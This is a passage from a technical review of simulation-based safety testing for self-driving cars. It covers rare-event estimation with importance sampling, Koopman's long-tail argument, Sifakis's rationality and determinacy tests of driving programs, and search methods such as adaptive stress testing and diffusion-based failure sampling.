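*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) describes a test of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from Comma AI. At the time, OpenPilot was installed in more than 4,500 cars and had driven over 10 million miles. The three researchers were at a company called Trustworthy AI, and two of them had worked on the highway study.

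They connected OpenPilot to the open-source simulator CARLA and again surrounded it with five imitation-learned drivers. With four weather variables added, each run had 426 disturbances. A run lasted up to 10 seconds, and a time to collision below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure.

Norden and colleagues first used multilevel splitting to move a set of runs towards failure, as subset simulation does. They then trained a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, on the failures they had found. They used the trained flow as the proposal q.

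Splitting alone reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten, but did worse than direct Monte Carlo for events more common than about one in a thousand. The flow produced about a thousand times as many of the most dangerous events as direct Monte Carlo and reduced the variance about a hundredfold. This comparison is fairer than the one in the highway study because direct Monte Carlo got extra runs to match the computation used in the splitting stage.

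OpenPilot failed about once in 10,000 runs. Each run covered 10 seconds at 20 metres per second, so this is about one failure every 1,250 miles. The direct Monte Carlo check used 160,000 runs, with only about 16 expected failures, so this reference figure has a relative error of around 25%.

The assumptions about the weather add more uncertainty. Norden and colleagues drew the weather from simple distributions rather than from records, and under these distributions it rains in 42% of runs. Rain was one of the main causes of failure, so a driver in a dry climate would presumably see a lower failure rate. The simulator had no model of radar, so the test left out the radar that most cars with OpenPilot had. It also left out the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

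The failures were more informative than the rate. They fell into four groups, defined by whether there was rain or direct sun and whether the difference in speed between the vehicles was small or large. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera. The vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used that information poorly. It relied on a position estimate that had moved forward, and accelerated into the other car. Neither component had failed badly by itself, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

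### Why the savings differ so much

The table compares these results by number of runs or, for the last two tests, by variance, which is an equivalent measure. The probabilities for Zhao and colleagues' tests follow from the number of runs direct Monte Carlo needed.

| Test | Random numbers per run | Event | Probability per run | Saving over direct Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in (Zhao and colleagues) | 3 | Conflict | 1 in 145 | 16 |
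| Leading car (Zhao and colleagues) | Over 100 | Conflict | 1 in 26,000 | 328 |
| Leading car (Zhao and colleagues) | Over 100 | Crash | 1 in 10 million | 112,000 |
| Rendered highway, lidar system (O'Kelly and colleagues) | About 500 | Very short time to collision | 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 540 | 2 to 16 |
| OpenPilot (Norden and colleagues) | 426 | Very short time to collision | 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |

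Rarity explains part of the pattern. Direct Monte Carlo can estimate a conflict rate of 1 in 145 in a few thousand runs, so importance sampling can save little computation. But some of the highway events were rarer than the conflicts with the leading car, and the saving was still far smaller.

Importance sampling can yield a large saving even with many dimensions. The number of dimensions is the usual explanation for the small savings on the highway, since O'Kelly and colleagues had to keep q close to p to stabilise the likelihood ratios. But the OpenPilot test varied the same 404 parameters and saved far more, and the leading-car test saved the most with over a hundred random numbers.

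How well q matches the failures seems to matter more. In the leading-car test, the known equations gave the exact direction in which to shift more than a hundred random terms, and Beh and colleagues found that the direction matters most. O'Kelly and colleagues had to estimate the direction from samples, and their proposal shifted each kind of disturbance separately. A normalizing flow can represent several separate groups of failures. OpenPilot's failures depended largely on a few variables, such as the weather and relative speeds.

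The largest savings therefore depend on knowing where the failures are. For a black box, a tester cannot be sure that q covers them all. Dietrich and colleagues' confidence bound allows for this, but with half the runs drawn from p, a tester would need at least 170 million runs to show that crashes are rarer than one in 10 million, compared with the 3,840 that sufficed when the equations were known.

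### Altering only the critical moments

All of these tests cover a short stretch of driving with at most a few other vehicles. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) wanted to let a vehicle drive for miles through continuous traffic and still get an unbiased estimate of its crash rate.

They first built a naturalistic environment from the Ann Arbor recordings and a second Michigan project with 108 drivers. Once a second, every background car chooses one of 33 actions: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. The probability of each action is how often recorded drivers took it in the same situation, as defined by the speeds and gaps around them. In 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, the speeds and gaps were very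 similar to the recorded ones.

This check is stronger evidence about ordinary driving than about crashes, because crashes depend on actions that few recorded drivers took. The environment also excludes some hazards. Feng and colleagues used only data from dry highways in daylight, and no background car can brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. Importance sampling cannot restore an action, such as harder braking, that has zero probability under p.

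If 20 background cars each make a choice every second for ten minutes, they make 12,000 choices. Altering the distribution of every one would make the weights useless. But most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. In the United States in 2018, crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of road deaths. Feng and colleagues therefore leave nearly all the choices alone:

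1. Each second, the program estimates how dangerous each possible action of each nearby car would be for the vehicle under test.
2. If none is dangerous, every car chooses according to p.
3. If one is, the program selects the car that poses the greatest challenge and draws its action from a distribution q that favours dangerous manoeuvres. All the others still follow p.
4. It multiplies the weight of the run by p/q for the selected car's action.

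The program learns the danger estimates by reinforcement learning before the test. Since the tester usually does not know how the vehicle under test will behave, the program trains against a *surrogate*, a stand-in model that can draw on test results from earlier vehicles.

The estimate stays unbiased because the unaltered choices cancel out. The probability of a run under p is the product of the probabilities of all its choices. Its probability under the altered environment is the same product except at the altered choices, so

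w = product of p/q over the altered choices only.

The program can use everything that has happened so far in a run to decide when to intervene. Given that history, q is still an ordinary probability distribution, so weighting by p/q still corrects exactly for the intervention. Suppose a driver would cut in dangerously once in 10,000 such moments, and q raises this to one in two. A crash that follows the cut-in then counts as 0.0002 of a crash. If the driver does not cut in, any later crash counts as 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, crashes.

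In the left-turn example, altering all 200 steps of a long run gives an average squared weight of nearly a billion, while altering only three steps in the same way gives 1.36. Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any rare event that depends on a small set of critical variables.

The method depends on the surrogate capturing those variables. If it misses a kind of danger, the resulting crashes occur only at their natural rate, each with a weight of around 1. Suppose these crashes have a probability of one in a million per run and the tester makes 10,000 runs. There is a 99% chance that none appears, and the estimate then omits them. If one appears, it adds one in 10,000 to the estimate, a hundred times the true probability of such crashes. The estimate is still unbiased, but a single test would be misleading either way.

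Feng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles in highway traffic, one controlled by a standard model of driving behaviour and the other by a network trained with deep reinforcement learning. They report that they measured the crash rates as accurately in the altered environment as in the naturalistic one, with several orders of magnitude less testing.

### Dense reinforcement learning

The next difficulty was training the background cars to choose the most useful manoeuvre. Liu and Feng use the term *curse of rarity* for the combination of rare critical events and many variables. It hampers the training of background cars for the same reason it hampers the training of driving policies.

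Feng, Liu and colleagues proposed *dense reinforcement learning* as a remedy in *Nature* in 2023. The method removes states that are not safety-critical from the training data and joins the rest together. If an hour of driving contains four critical seconds, the network learns from a sequence of four steps instead of 3,600, and the method credits the outcome of the run to the decisions that could have affected it.

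This editing applies only to training. During a test, the simulator still runs every second of the drive, and the likelihood ratios correct for each altered action. The trained network only supplies q, so a badly trained network makes the test less efficient but does not bias it, as long as q can produce every crash that p can. The same editing can be used to train the vehicle under test.

The *Nature* paper reports that the trained background cars speed up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 compared with the naturalistic environment. The team also used augmented reality to test a real automated vehicle on a highway track and an urban track. The other cars existed only in a simulation synchronised with the vehicle's movements, so it could collide with them without damage.

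These track tests use a real car's steering and braking instead of simulated vehicle dynamics, which makes them more realistic than a purely simulated test. But they cannot show whether the car's sensors would have detected the other vehicles.

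## The case that searching a simulator is not enough

All the methods described so far search a simulator that people have built. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that any such search can show that a self-driving car is safe, because roads contain too many kinds of rare hazard for developers to find and fix one at a time. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on formal verification, reaches a similar conclusion. He and his co-authors argue that passing some tests is good evidence of how a driving program will handle other situations only if the program behaves consistently, and that most current programs do not.

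### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Developers of self-driving cars often drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, warns that this process may never make a car safe enough if surprises on real roads have a *heavy tail*, which is roughly what others call a long tail.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average. There are 100 kinds of surprise in the first case and 100,000 in the second, each a thousand times rarer. The developers test the car for a billion miles. The table shows what they see and what their repairs achieve, assuming that surprises arrive at random.

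| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Distance between surprises of any kind | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different kinds among them | 100 | About 995 |
| Distance between surprises after fixing 100 kinds | No surprises left | 1.001 million miles |
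| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | No surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

With 100 kinds, there is a 99.5% chance that every one appears during the test, in which case the repairs remove all the risk. With 100,000 kinds, the developers fix almost ten times as many faults, but the rate of surprises falls by only 1%. To halve that rate, they would have to see half of the kinds, which would take about 69 billion miles, more than 250 times the driverless distance Waymo had reported by July 2026.

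The developers could at least tell which situation they were in by how often surprises repeated. With 100 kinds, they would see each kind about ten times, while with 100,000 they would see about 995 kinds, about 990 of them only once. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), another post on Koopman's blog, suggests tracking how often new surprises appear, but warns that a long wait for the next one doesn't mean the developers have found them all.

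The calculation assumes that all kinds are equally common and that each repair fixes only one. Real hazards surely differ in frequency, so early repairs would help more than calculated. One repair may also fix several kinds. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 2,000 groups of 50, and a repair for one kind works for its whole group. A billion miles of driving would then reveal about 39% of the groups, and the distance between surprises would rise to only 1.65 million miles.

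Whether real roads resemble the second case is an empirical question. Koopman's 2018 slides contain no measurements of how often real surprises occur, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He was more definite later, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that the number of such hazards is infinite for practical purposes, and that recalls and news reports suggest the industry is struggling with them. He also regards the use of remote assistants, whom a robotaxi contacts for help in uncertain situations, as an admission that companies cannot train for every hazard. Their use is fairly weak evidence about the shape of the tail, because a company might employ remote assistants even if a few common problems accounted for most of the calls.

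Koopman accepts that developers don't need to catch every hazard, only enough that people are willing to live with the remaining risk. He thinks reaching that point is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

### Exposure to the world

A search algorithm can find rare hazards far faster than a fleet of test cars can, so the numbers above would matter less if the simulator contained all 100,000 kinds of hazard. Koopman argues that a billion miles on real roads would both test how often the car fails and expose it to a billion miles' worth of odd events. Simulated miles expose the car to odd events only if someone has already put those events into the simulator.

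*Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* describes a self-driving test car that went to Australia and had trouble with kangaroos. Its software estimated an animal's distance by assuming the animal's feet were on the ground.

The post also distinguishes hazards of planning, such as a car that turns across the ego vehicle's path, from hazards of perception, such as a yellow shape that could be a person or a loose tarpaulin. Most of the searches described so far changed how road users moved, and few changed how anything looked, although the OpenPilot test varied the weather.

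Some hazards come from combinations of familiar objects. Koopman imagines a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding up a portable stop sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any reasonable set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they combine, and the number of combinations is enormous.

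Under the international standard ISO 21448, developers look for hazardous situations, reduce the risk from each, and continue until they have covered enough of them. Koopman thinks this works well for driver assistance, where a system that helps nine times out of ten is still useful as long as it does no harm the tenth time. A driverless car has nobody to take over when it meets a situation that the developers missed. He therefore wants cars to detect when a situation is new and stay safe anyway. That problem is also unsolved, since machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

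### Passing the hard case and failing the easy one

Sifakis's objection would apply even to a simulator that contained every hazard. Engineers cannot try every input to a complex system, so they rely on *coverage*, meaning a reason to think that the tests they ran represent the ones they didn't. For ordinary software, they can check that the tests exercised every instruction or every branch of the program. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that driving has no sound equivalent. In it, Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe two properties that would let a tester generalise from a few tests, and show that most of the driving programs they tried lack them.

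The first, *rationality*, means that a program that passes a hard case also passes easier cases of the same kind. A case is at least as hard as another if every manoeuvre that is safe in it is also safe in the other.

Suppose the ego vehicle has to yield before joining a main road. It is 20 metres from the merging point and moving at 5 metres per second. A car on the main road is approaching at the speed limit of 15 metres per second, and another car is standing still in the lane beyond the merging point. The ego vehicle can wait, or it can accelerate and merge first. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the merging point after 2.62 seconds at a speed of 10.25 metres per second. Ignoring the lengths of the cars, merging first is safe if

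- the approaching car starts at least 2.62 × 15, or about 39, metres from the merging point; and
- the stationary car is at least 10.5 metres beyond it, which is the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared (10.25² / (2 × 5)).

The hardest case that allows the merge has distances of 39 and 10.5 metres. If both distances are longer, the same manoeuvre is still safe. A tester who knew that the program was rational could therefore test only cases near this limit.

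Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs. Four (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) have separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end systems, in which a neural network learns the whole task. The tests covered merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. For each starting position and speed of the ego vehicle, the team varied the distances of the other two vehicles.

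Five of the eight programs passed some hard cases but failed easier ones. Apollo did so in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. Each of the four end-to-end systems did so in one or two types of scenario, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. Apollo also waited in 12.7% of its merging tests even though it had enough room to go. The other three programs showed no irrational safety failures, but that doesn't prove they are rational.

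Failures close to the limit were much more common. There, programs often set off when they no longer had time to get through. All eight made this mistake in at least one type of scenario, and Transfuser made it in 71.5% of its tests at junctions with yield signs. Searches are good at finding these failures, but failures in easy cases are harder to anticipate. In one merging test, LMDrive correctly went ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merging point. When the team added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited, though the second car did not affect whether the merge was safe.

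A falsification tool can report a violation without assuming rationality. But if it has searched only the hardest cases and found nothing, confidence in the easier cases depends on that assumption. Importance sampling has a related problem, since proposals that favour short gaps, as in the cut-in tests, will probably miss a car's occasional failures when the gap is long.

### Starting in the middle of a manoeuvre

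The other property, *determinacy*, means that a program that completes a manoeuvre safely would also complete it safely if started from any point along the way. A car braking from 30 metres per second to a stop passes through 27.5 metres per second. If a new test starts at that speed, with the same distance left, the car should stop in time again. A car that brakes at a constant rate always will, because its stopping distance depends only on its current speed.

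All of the eight programs except LGSVL failed this test for braking, and all eight failed the equivalent test for acceleration. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test began at 27.5 metres per second than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30, and Autoware needed 22.1 metres more. In a test at a junction, the Carla program accelerated from 5 metres per second and crossed safely ahead of an approaching car. After 2.7 metres it was moving at 6.3 metres per second, and the other car was 20.75 metres from the conflict point. When a new test started with exactly those positions and speeds, the program accelerated more gently and collided with the other car.

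The programs may be less erratic than the braking results suggest, because position and speed may leave out part of the car's state. One car may already be braking, while another that starts a test at the same speed has to detect the obstacle first. If that takes 0.8 to 0.95 seconds, a car travelling at 27.5 metres per second covers 22 to 26 metres before it brakes. A tester still has to start tests from many more conditions than a coverage argument based on position and speed would require.

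Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot provide the guarantees a driverless car needs, and that developers should design driving programs to be rational and determinate from the start. They doubt that anyone can do this for end-to-end systems. They are pessimistic partly because they set a strict standard, about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. At 25 miles per hour, that is one failure in 2.5 billion miles, about 27 times rarer than road deaths in the figures Kalra and Paddock used. Li and colleagues also did not test any commercial robotaxi, so their experiments show that developers cannot assume a driving program is rational and determinate, but not how common the problem is in deployed cars.

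### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Li and colleagues also question what the failures from a simulator search show. A *false rejection* occurs when a test counts a crash against the system although no driver in the same car could have avoided it, as with the rammings that an unrestricted falsification search soon finds. The paper collects several counts of crashes in which the system under test was not to blame:

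| Source of the simulated crashes | Crashes | Not the fault of the system under test |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer, a search tool | 192 | 151 |
| Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 |
| DriveFuzz, a search tool | 31 | 10 |

These figures measure blame, and a vehicle that is not to blame for a crash might still have been able to avoid it. If another car runs a stop sign, the ego vehicle is not at fault, but an alert driver might have braked in time. Some of the crashes in the table may therefore reveal real weaknesses. The total number of crashes is also a poor guide. Another tool, DoppelTest, produced 52 crashes, but these were only four distinct situations repeated with irrelevant changes.

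A *false acceptance* is the opposite error, in which a careless system passes by luck. Suppose two cars approach a merging point at the same constant speed and collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If each starts at a random distance between 0 and 100 metres, they miss each other 81% of the time even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car. Li and colleagues therefore want tests that the ego vehicle will fail unless it changes its speed. By the same reasoning, driving a long distance without a crash is weak evidence of safety unless the tester knows how many conflicts the car had to resolve.

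Sifakis applied this to simulated mileage in October 2026. According to 肖 (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with the Turing Award winner Sifakis"), he dismissed an unnamed American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident as technically meaningless. A company would have to relate its simulated miles to real ones, he said, and state the weather, roads and vehicle configurations it had simulated. Even then, he added, there would be no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe without a coverage criterion. He estimated that driving consists of about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can verify these separately, but they also need to verify the combinations, which is harder.

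Sifakis has a stake in the industry. Since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre of CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. But his objection doesn't depend on his position. Companies still advertise simulated distance, and Baidu's Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, according to The Standard's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu presents this as training for its cars, not as proof that they are safe.

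### What the searchers claim

Researchers who develop search methods can accept much of this argument. Liu and Feng describe the supply of low-probability hazards as "seemingly endless". Sinha and colleagues present neural bridge sampling as a way to find failure modes, estimate their rates and compare models. Their mathematical guarantees concern the accuracy of an estimate within a simulator and the computation it requires. A failure found by searching is useful to engineers even if others remain. Li and colleagues, for example, found faults in all eight programs by systematically varying the positions of simulated cars.

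Toolmakers make similarly limited claims. NVIDIA's Halos SAFE combines simulation with road tests and monitoring of cars in service, but it does not by itself guarantee that a vehicle is safe, according to Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*.

The searchers can also filter out scenarios in which a crash is unavoidable. One method runs a trusted driving program, called a reference controller, in each scenario and keeps the scenario only if that program avoids a crash. Another uses a constraint solver to look for a sequence of actions that would have been safe. Li and colleagues reply that a perfect filter is as hard to build as a perfect autopilot. With a mediocre reference controller, the filter also discards scenarios where avoiding a crash is very hard but possible, which are among the most informative. Li and colleagues calculate the limit directly, as in the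 merging example, but only for simple conflicts in which the ego vehicle has to yield to one other car.

An imperfect filter is still useful to an engineer looking for faults, who loses only the scenarios it wrongly discards. It is more of a problem for a regulator, who needs to know what the absence of further failures means. Once both sides agree that a search can find real faults, four questions still divide them:

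- *Does a search find all the failures that matter?* Li and colleagues' results suggest that failures can occur in easy cases where nobody would think to look. The searchers hope that better algorithms and statistical bounds can limit how much they miss.
- *Do simulated failures and probabilities hold in the real world?* A failure rate is useful for a decision only if the simulator and p(x) are accurate enough, and Sifakis wants companies to demonstrate the connection.
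- *Can a simulator contain hazards that nobody thought of?* Koopman's kangaroo is a problem for every search method, unless developers can generate new kinds of hazard without first meeting them on the road.
- *Does training on found failures make a system safer?* If each repair fixes one rare hazard, the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise barely improves. It could improve a great deal if repairs generalise widely, or get worse if they introduce new faults.

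## Does a search find all the failures that matter?

Even if the simulator matches reality exactly and p(x) is correct, a search can still miss failures, because it makes a limited number of runs and its algorithm is more likely to find some failures than others. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the search. An engineer repairing faults needs one example of each failure mode, while an estimate of the failure rate has to include every mode that accounts for a large share of the failure probability.

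### A failure on the other side

In the earlier worked example, a system failed when a standard normal disturbance, X, was above 4. Now suppose it also fails when X is below −3.5. X could be the error in a car's measurement of the gap ahead. A large positive error makes the car follow too closely, and a large negative one makes it brake so hard that the car behind hits it. The true failure probability is

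p = P(X > 4) + P(X < −3.5) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ + 23.3 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.

A tester who knows only about the first mode centres the proposal on 4, as before. The cross-entropy method would choose nearly the same proposal if its score were X itself. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an error of about 2% estimated from the sample variance, but the true value is eight times higher.

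This proposal produces a value below −3.5 about once in 31 trillion draws. Such a draw would have a weight of at least e²², or 3.6 billion, and a single one among 10,000 runs would raise the estimated probability to about 360,000. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because its expected value includes these impossible estimates, which no tester will see in practice. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about nine quadrillion runs. The sample variance doesn't reveal this problem, because it is calculated only from the draws that occurred.

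Another check is whether the weights of all the runs, including the safe ones, average 1, as they should. Here the average would usually be lower, because the proposal draws few samples from much of the ordinary range of X. But it would be just as low if X > 4 were the only failure and the estimate were right.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. The system fails when X is above γ or below −kγ, and the proposal is centred on γ. For any k between 0 and 3, the true relative variance grows exponentially with γ, yet a sample of realistic size will almost certainly give an estimate near P(X > γ) and a sample variance that looks acceptable. If k is well above 1, the missed failures below −kγ are so rare that the estimate is nearly right. But in the example, k is 0.875 and the missed failures account for 88% of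 the failure probability.

The same thing happened in a two-dimensional test with two failure modes. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one mode and underestimated the failure probability by about half, while its apparent relative error mostly stayed below 5%. Multilevel splitting, which uses no proposal distribution, underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions.

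A mixture would also solve the worked example. If half the draws came from a distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −3.5, about 680 runs would give a relative error of 10%. The hard part is discovering that the second mode exists. On a problem with three failure regions in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, a light-tailed proposal lost the third region and a heavier-tailed one was more likely to find it. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) borrows techniques from evolutionary algorithms that search for several optima at once. The paper reports that its method consistently avoided the breakdowns of existing methods on several multimodal test functions.

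Direct Monte Carlo can guard against a missed failure mode with little computation if the mode is not too rare. In the worked example, 10,000 direct runs have a 90% chance of producing at least one failure below −3.5. The same number of runs would probably miss a mode with a probability of one in a million.

### Two searches of a commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) compared two searches on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Six of the nine researchers were at Stanford and three were at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that helped fund the work.

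In the simulated test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the search adds errors to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. The disturbance model is a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance. Its standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres at 50 metres. With these errors, a standard car-following formula collided in 40% of runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs of direct Monte Carlo. By the rule of three, its collision rate in this one scenario could still be as high as 0.15%.

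Adaptive stress testing trained a neural network to choose the errors. The other search was *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, had introduced to find a representative set of failures instead of the single most likely one. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Such a network learns from examples to which a program has added random noise in small steps, until nothing but noise remains. It learns to reverse each step, so it can then turn fresh noise into new examples. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances, and the network also receives the robustness value of each, which in the truck test is the shortest distance to the other vehicle. The search proceeds as follows:

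1. Draw sequences from p(x), simulate them, and train the network on the results. Set a threshold that separates the worst 30% to 50% of the runs from the rest.
2. Ask the network for sequences with robustness values between the threshold and failure.
3. Simulate these sequences to find their actual robustness values, and lower the threshold to match the worst 30% to 50% of them.
4. Retrain the network on the runs collected so far that are close enough to failure, and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

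This resembles the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent many separate groups of failures, while a normal distribution has only one centre. The published algorithm does not weight the runs by p(x)/q(x) when it retrains, so the network is not guaranteed to produce failures in their natural proportions, and only experiments can show how close it comes.

Warner and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 runs and then tested it on 300 more:

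| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-density of the collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | About 3% | −1,491 |

The diffusion method's collisions were far more likely under the disturbance model. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because Warner and colleagues do not give the run lengths. Each log-density is a sum over all the steps up to the collision, so a shorter run scores better.

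### Why the search for the likeliest failure missed it

The reward partly explains why a method designed to find the most likely failure found much less likely ones. It adds up the log-densities of the errors and subtracts a penalty if the run ends without a collision. Suppose the same errors can cause a collision in one run but not in another. One pattern of errors has a log-density of −1,500 and causes a collision half the time, while a cruder pattern has a log-density of −2,900 and always causes one. With a penalty of 5,000, their average rewards are −1,500 − 2,500 = −4,000 and −2,900, so the network learns the cruder pattern. With a penalty of 500, the averages are −1,750 and −2,900, so it learns the likelier one.

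Warner and colleagues saw roughly this trade-off when they varied the penalty, with 300 training runs per setting:

| Penalty for no collision | Runs with a collision | Average log-density |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

The pattern is uneven, probably because chance has a large effect on the results of so few training runs. The team chose 5,000 for the main test. Longer training might have produced likelier collisions, but their simulation time was limited.

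The collisions found by adaptive stress testing also resembled one another, a problem called *mode collapse*. Once a network has learned one reliable way to cause a collision, trying another usually lowers its reward, so it keeps repeating the first. The sideways errors followed nearly the same course every time. They first shifted the vehicle's apparent position to the right, which served no purpose, and then to the left, which was necessary to cause a collision. The errors along the road varied more and fell into three groups.

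These collisions still revealed a real weakness. When the team moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away, the same trained network caused a collision in all 100 runs of each version. They also extracted a typical error pattern from each of the three groups, and these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion method's collisions as more diverse, but they analysed patterns only in the collisions from adaptive stress testing. The diffusion method produced just nine collisions in 300 test runs, too few to show much about variety. The researchers blamed the planner for five of them and classed the other four as unavoidable, because stopping in time would have required braking harder than the truck's limit of 7 metres per second squared. On average, though, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact,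 so a planner that had reacted earlier might have avoided some of the "unavoidable" collisions.

### Checking against the true failures

The evidence that the diffusion method finds varied failures comes from simpler systems, where researchers could also collect failures by direct Monte Carlo. Delecki and colleagues gathered 1,000 failures this way in each of five tests. For a simulated lunar lander with a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, this took two billion runs, or 520 days of computing on one processor core. They measured *coverage*, the share of these Monte Carlo failures that had at least one generated run close by. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

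| Test | Method | Generated runs that failed | Coverage of true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy, two normal distributions | 0% | – |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Cross-entropy, two normal distributions | 42% | 34% |

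A search can have low coverage without missing a failure mode. Delecki and colleagues found no distinct groups among the F-16's failures, so adaptive stress testing apparently returned near-copies of one failure from a single broad group. An engineer might learn what to repair from that one example but could not use it to estimate the failure rate.

The diffusion method also misses some failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) applied a version of it to a car crossing a junction, with random starting positions and speeds. They trained a separate model for each direction another car could come from. Coverage was 90% for cars from the north, 80% for the south and 78% for the east, but only 43% for the west. The cross-entropy method did worse, with 24% coverage for the west and no failures found for the south.

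For cars from the north, the cross-entropy method produced failures nearly three times as often as the diffusion model but covered only about half as many of the true failures. Wang and colleagues explain that a model cannot reach unusual failures without also trying sequences that turn out to be safe. A high failure rate is therefore not good evidence that a search was thorough.

They knew the search had missed more than half of the western failures only because they had also run 50 million direct simulations for that direction, which found 1,083 failures. The southern case took 707 million simulations. Without a check of this size, a tester would not know that failures were missing, but a tester who could run one would hardly need the search.

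### Rewarding variety

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) addresses mode collapse directly by adding a reward for paths that differ from those of earlier failures, and reports a more diverse set of failures as a result. The reward works only if different paths correspond to different faults. Two crashes can follow different paths and have the same cause, and a car that misjudges gaps in two separate ways may crash along nearly the same path.

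Map coverage can also be a poor measure of how varied a search's failures are. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) describes a search with one component that finds new failure modes and another that explores around each of them. Without the first component, the search still covered most of the map, but its failures were no more varied than those of a random search.

*Dynasto* (2026) groups failures into clusters and counts the clusters. A search that varied both the starting conditions and the other road users' behaviour found about 22% more clusters than one that varied only the behaviour. A genetic algorithm found slightly more clusters than random sampling of the starting conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of what to vary seems to have mattered more than the search method.

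Failures also vary in severity. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tested search methods on a four-legged robot. A search that aimed for coverage found more failures at several levels of severity than a rival method, which concentrated on cases close to the failure threshold and often missed the worst failures. The comparison used only 30 runs per search and two repetitions.

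*WM-Cov* (2026) recommends that testers report the number of distinct failure modes, duplicates and invalid runs alongside the number of valid failures. These counts would show when a tool had found the same crash repeatedly, but they cannot reveal failure modes that the tool never found.

### Measuring the space a search has explored

When a search finds nothing, testers would like to know how thoroughly it looked. *Dispersion* measures the size of the largest unexplored region, and *star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread. Researchers have usually applied such measures to the states that a system reaches, but Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, point out that a black box may hide its states and that some states may be unreachable. They measure coverage of the inputs instead. They divide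 the input space into l equal cells, count the N cells that contain at least one test, and define *cell occupancy* as

H = log N / log l.

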